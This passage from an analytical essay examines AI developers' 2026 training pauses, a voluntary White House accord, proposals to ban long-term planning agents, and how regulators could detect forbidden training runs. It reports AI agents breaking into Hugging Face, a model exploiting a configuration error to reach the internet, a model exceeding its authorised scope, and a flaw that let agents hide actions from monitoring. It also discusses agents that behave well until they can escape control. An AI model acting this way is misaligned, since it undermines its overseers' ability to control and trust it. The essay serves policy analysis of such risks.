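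Karnofsky has compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which one mine can hurt everyone. He thought the situation would be nerve-racking even if a safe system took only about 10 per cent more effort than a dangerous one, because so many people might try to build one without the extra effort.

### How the companies behaved in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The game predicts this when x is small, because a developer with a close rival risks being overtaken if it waits.

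By the summer, companies were pausing some of their work anyway. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its training and moved resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused reinforcement learning meant for deployment for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (sets of tasks in which a model acts and earns rewards) for several weeks.

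The companies then called for a general slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI's abilities were improving too fast for work on preventing the risks to keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. ABC News (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, named competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to slowing down.

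Later that month, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

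On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off *pretraining* its next model. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved security and alignment. He said no incident had caused it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

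### Which measures restrained outcome-based training

Most of these measures delayed training without changing what it rewards.

| Measure in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | Effect on outcome-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning meant for deployment | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Delayed it |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Limited the tasks for a time |
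| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October | Delayed it, then removed internet access |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | October release dropped | None, since the model already existed |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Delayed it for that model |

OpenAI's internet ban comes closest to a lasting restraint. A model in training can no longer learn strategies that work by acting on outside websites, however well they would be rewarded. But OpenAI still trains its models by rewarding results. Anthropic's August pause also targeted particular kinds of reinforcement learning, but it lasted only weeks.

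Anthropic's November delay is the hardest to assess. Developers usually do outcome-based training after pretraining, so the delay will postpone outcome-based training for the next model. In the meantime, the company could use the same computers to train its existing models on outcomes. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected something similar, asking whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now move on to later stages of training, as in its normal cycle. Another replied that a public statement made such a trick risky, because an employee could expose it.

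Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more suspicious, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The prospectus for the company's stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. That is some evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Meanwhile, Anthropic had released new models on 22 September and 9 November.

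Tech Trenches also describes a rule Anthropic has set for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Research on safety, security and alignment is exempt, and the company decides which research qualifies. If a developer produced a frontier model every six months, the rule would keep each one out of capabilities research for about 8 per cent of the time until the next. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would be a third to a half of that time.

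Six weeks is substantial in an industry where, according to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But WPXI also reports an estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR made the estimate after Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data. At that speed, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would achieve in the other 46 weeks of the year what would previously have taken 92.

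Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the delay was announced, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes.

### Do warning signs make developers stop?

Christiano and Alfour argued in 2022 about whether developers would hold back. Christiano guessed that they would delay by three to six months if the risks looked significant but somewhat subtle, and by one to two years in a typical case that still ended badly. He expected laboratory demonstrations and failed attempts by AI systems to take control, and thought these would convince the leading companies. Alfour doubted that demonstrations would persuade anyone. He also expected a dangerous AI to behave well in the real world until it was strong enough to take control.

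Events in 2026 give each of them some support. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in the real world well before they could have taken control of anything, and the company responded by stopping some of its training. This is roughly the kind of warning Christiano expected. But the pauses in training lasted weeks, and only a delayed release came close to his three to six months. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June.

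Another company might also have ignored the warnings. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, criticises the "race to the top", Anthropic's strategy of showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them. Amodei tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. Thezvi accepts that this works to a degree. But a company has to stay near the front to have that influence, which encourages the others to race as well. He also considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

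### A voluntary agreement

In the game, two developers that both prefer restraint need a way to bind themselves to it. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that sets out four layers of control. The companies will monitor their models in training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results.

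The accord sets no limit on how companies train their models. A developer could reward an AI for the results of plans nobody understands and still comply fully, as long as its monitoring worked. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord could still change developers' incentives by making each company's conduct easier for others to see. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). But rivals learn nothing from an auditor that reports only to the company's board. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) says the accord has a giant loophole and asks who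 will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments, so she knows the business but would also gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

### A ban on long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents* and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period.

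Cohen and colleagues favour a ban over licensing systems that pass a test because, they argue, no test of a sufficiently capable agent could be both safe and informative. To learn whether the agent would escape human control if it could, testers would have to give it a real opportunity, which is dangerous. If the opportunity is fake, a capable agent may notice and behave well until it gets a real one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which shows that a test can do harm even with agents far weaker than those Cohen and colleagues had in mind.

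Regulators therefore need to decide which systems are too dangerous before anyone builds them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators estimate the resources, such as computing power, needed to produce an agent with specified dangerous abilities. Developers would have to report any such resources they hold, including large trained models that someone could turn into an agent.

This would change the game directly. Suppose x is 10 and the law fines a developer F for deploying. Holding back is then better, whatever the rival does, if the expected fine exceeds 20. F must therefore be above 20 if regulators catch every breach, and above 80 if they catch one in four. A fine of 80 would take nearly everything a developer has when both hold back.

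### What the law covers now

No major jurisdiction bans AI systems for planning far ahead or for making plans that people cannot understand. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain uses, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers that meet these requirements may still train models on outcomes.

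California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market listing.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though the White House might resist. Baker Botts describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation into whether leading AI companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. The commission can use such a case to punish a company after its agents cause harm or it misleads its customers, but not to address a dangerous training run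 that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

Amodei's proposals would go further. WPXI reports that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a rule that blocks the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. This is the nearest thing to an enforceable limit that the head of a leading company has proposed, but it would restrict models based on their capabilities, regardless of how they choose plans. Pacing in general also targets capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed within a jurisdiction. A slower pace gives people longer to learn how to judge an AI's plans, but the AI may still be trained on outcomes.

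### How anyone would detect a breach

A regulator would need to know both that a large training run was taking place and what it rewarded. Very large runs are hard to hide because they need huge numbers of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city. Regulators could register chips when manufacturers sell them and compare a data centre's power use with what its owner has reported.

Outsiders would find it much harder to tell what a training run rewards. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing to have the model attempt tasks, which can look from outside like a model answering customers. Developers can also spread these attempts over several sites.

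An inspector inside the company could read the training code to see whether later rewards count towards earlier actions, which MONA rules out. The inspector would also have to find out whether outcomes had influenced the overseers' ratings. If a developer uses many runs, somebody has to choose which to examine. Inspectors who pick 5 per cent of runs at random have a 64 per cent chance of catching a company that makes 20 forbidden runs, but only a 5 per cent chance of catching one that makes a single forbidden run. Random checks therefore need to be combined with compulsory inspection of the largest runs.

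Amodei has called for evaluators with "employee-like access", and earlier outside reviews suggest how useful this could be. METR could estimate Anthropic's pace only because the company opened its internal data and let staff give interviews. METR and Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot. The Straits Times reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Both companies had agreed to be reviewed, but a law would have to give inspectors the same access at a company that didn't want them.

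Detection is even harder across borders. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow down, with shared control of new chips and audits of every data centre. The scenario's designers estimated about a 10 per cent chance that a secret project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being caught. They were more worried about the agreement itself, and estimated about a 50 per cent chance that it would dissolve or be badly weakened by then.

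### The case against a ban

Amodei supports a slower pace but considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that stopping would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A ban on one kind of agent is narrower than a general stop, but the same objections apply if that kind is much more capable than the rest. In the game, if a ban binds only one developer, that developer gets 80 − x and its rival gets 130 − x.

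How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A country with a six-month lead could delay two generations of models by 90 days each before it lost the lead, assuming its rival kept going at the same speed. That allows a modest delay, but a permanent ban would need the other country to join. The AI Futures Project originally imagined an international agreement coming first, but now thinks it may be better to start with domestic regulation.

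According to Baker Botts, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create a "moat" against competitors. A large company can afford to host inspectors and hire lawyers to deal with them, but a new one may not be able to. Such rules would have some value for safety, because the most optimistic developer is less likely to make a mistake when there are fewer developers, but they would also give a few companies a lot of power.

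People who doubt that long-range planning brings much advantage, such as Barak and Edelman, have less reason to want a ban, since developers would gain little from what it forbids. But if they are right, nobody would lose much by obeying it.

Defining which systems to restrict may be the greatest difficulty. A company could train an AI only on tasks that take a day, then run it every day for ten years, giving it notes from the day before. The training would be short-term, yet the whole system might pursue a long-term goal. Regulators could judge the whole system instead, but then they might have to ban ordinary software that schedules maintenance for a power station. Limits on computing power are easier to apply but go out of date. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, after three years a developer could reach that ability with less than 4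 per cent of the original amount.

A ban on long-term planning would also miss some of the plans that worried ARC, such as the SmartVault's, which take only minutes. Lawmakers could instead forbid an AI to carry out any plan that its owner cannot explain. That rule would cover the SmartVault, but it would also forbid using the Princeton team's wireless chips, which engineers can test without understanding them.
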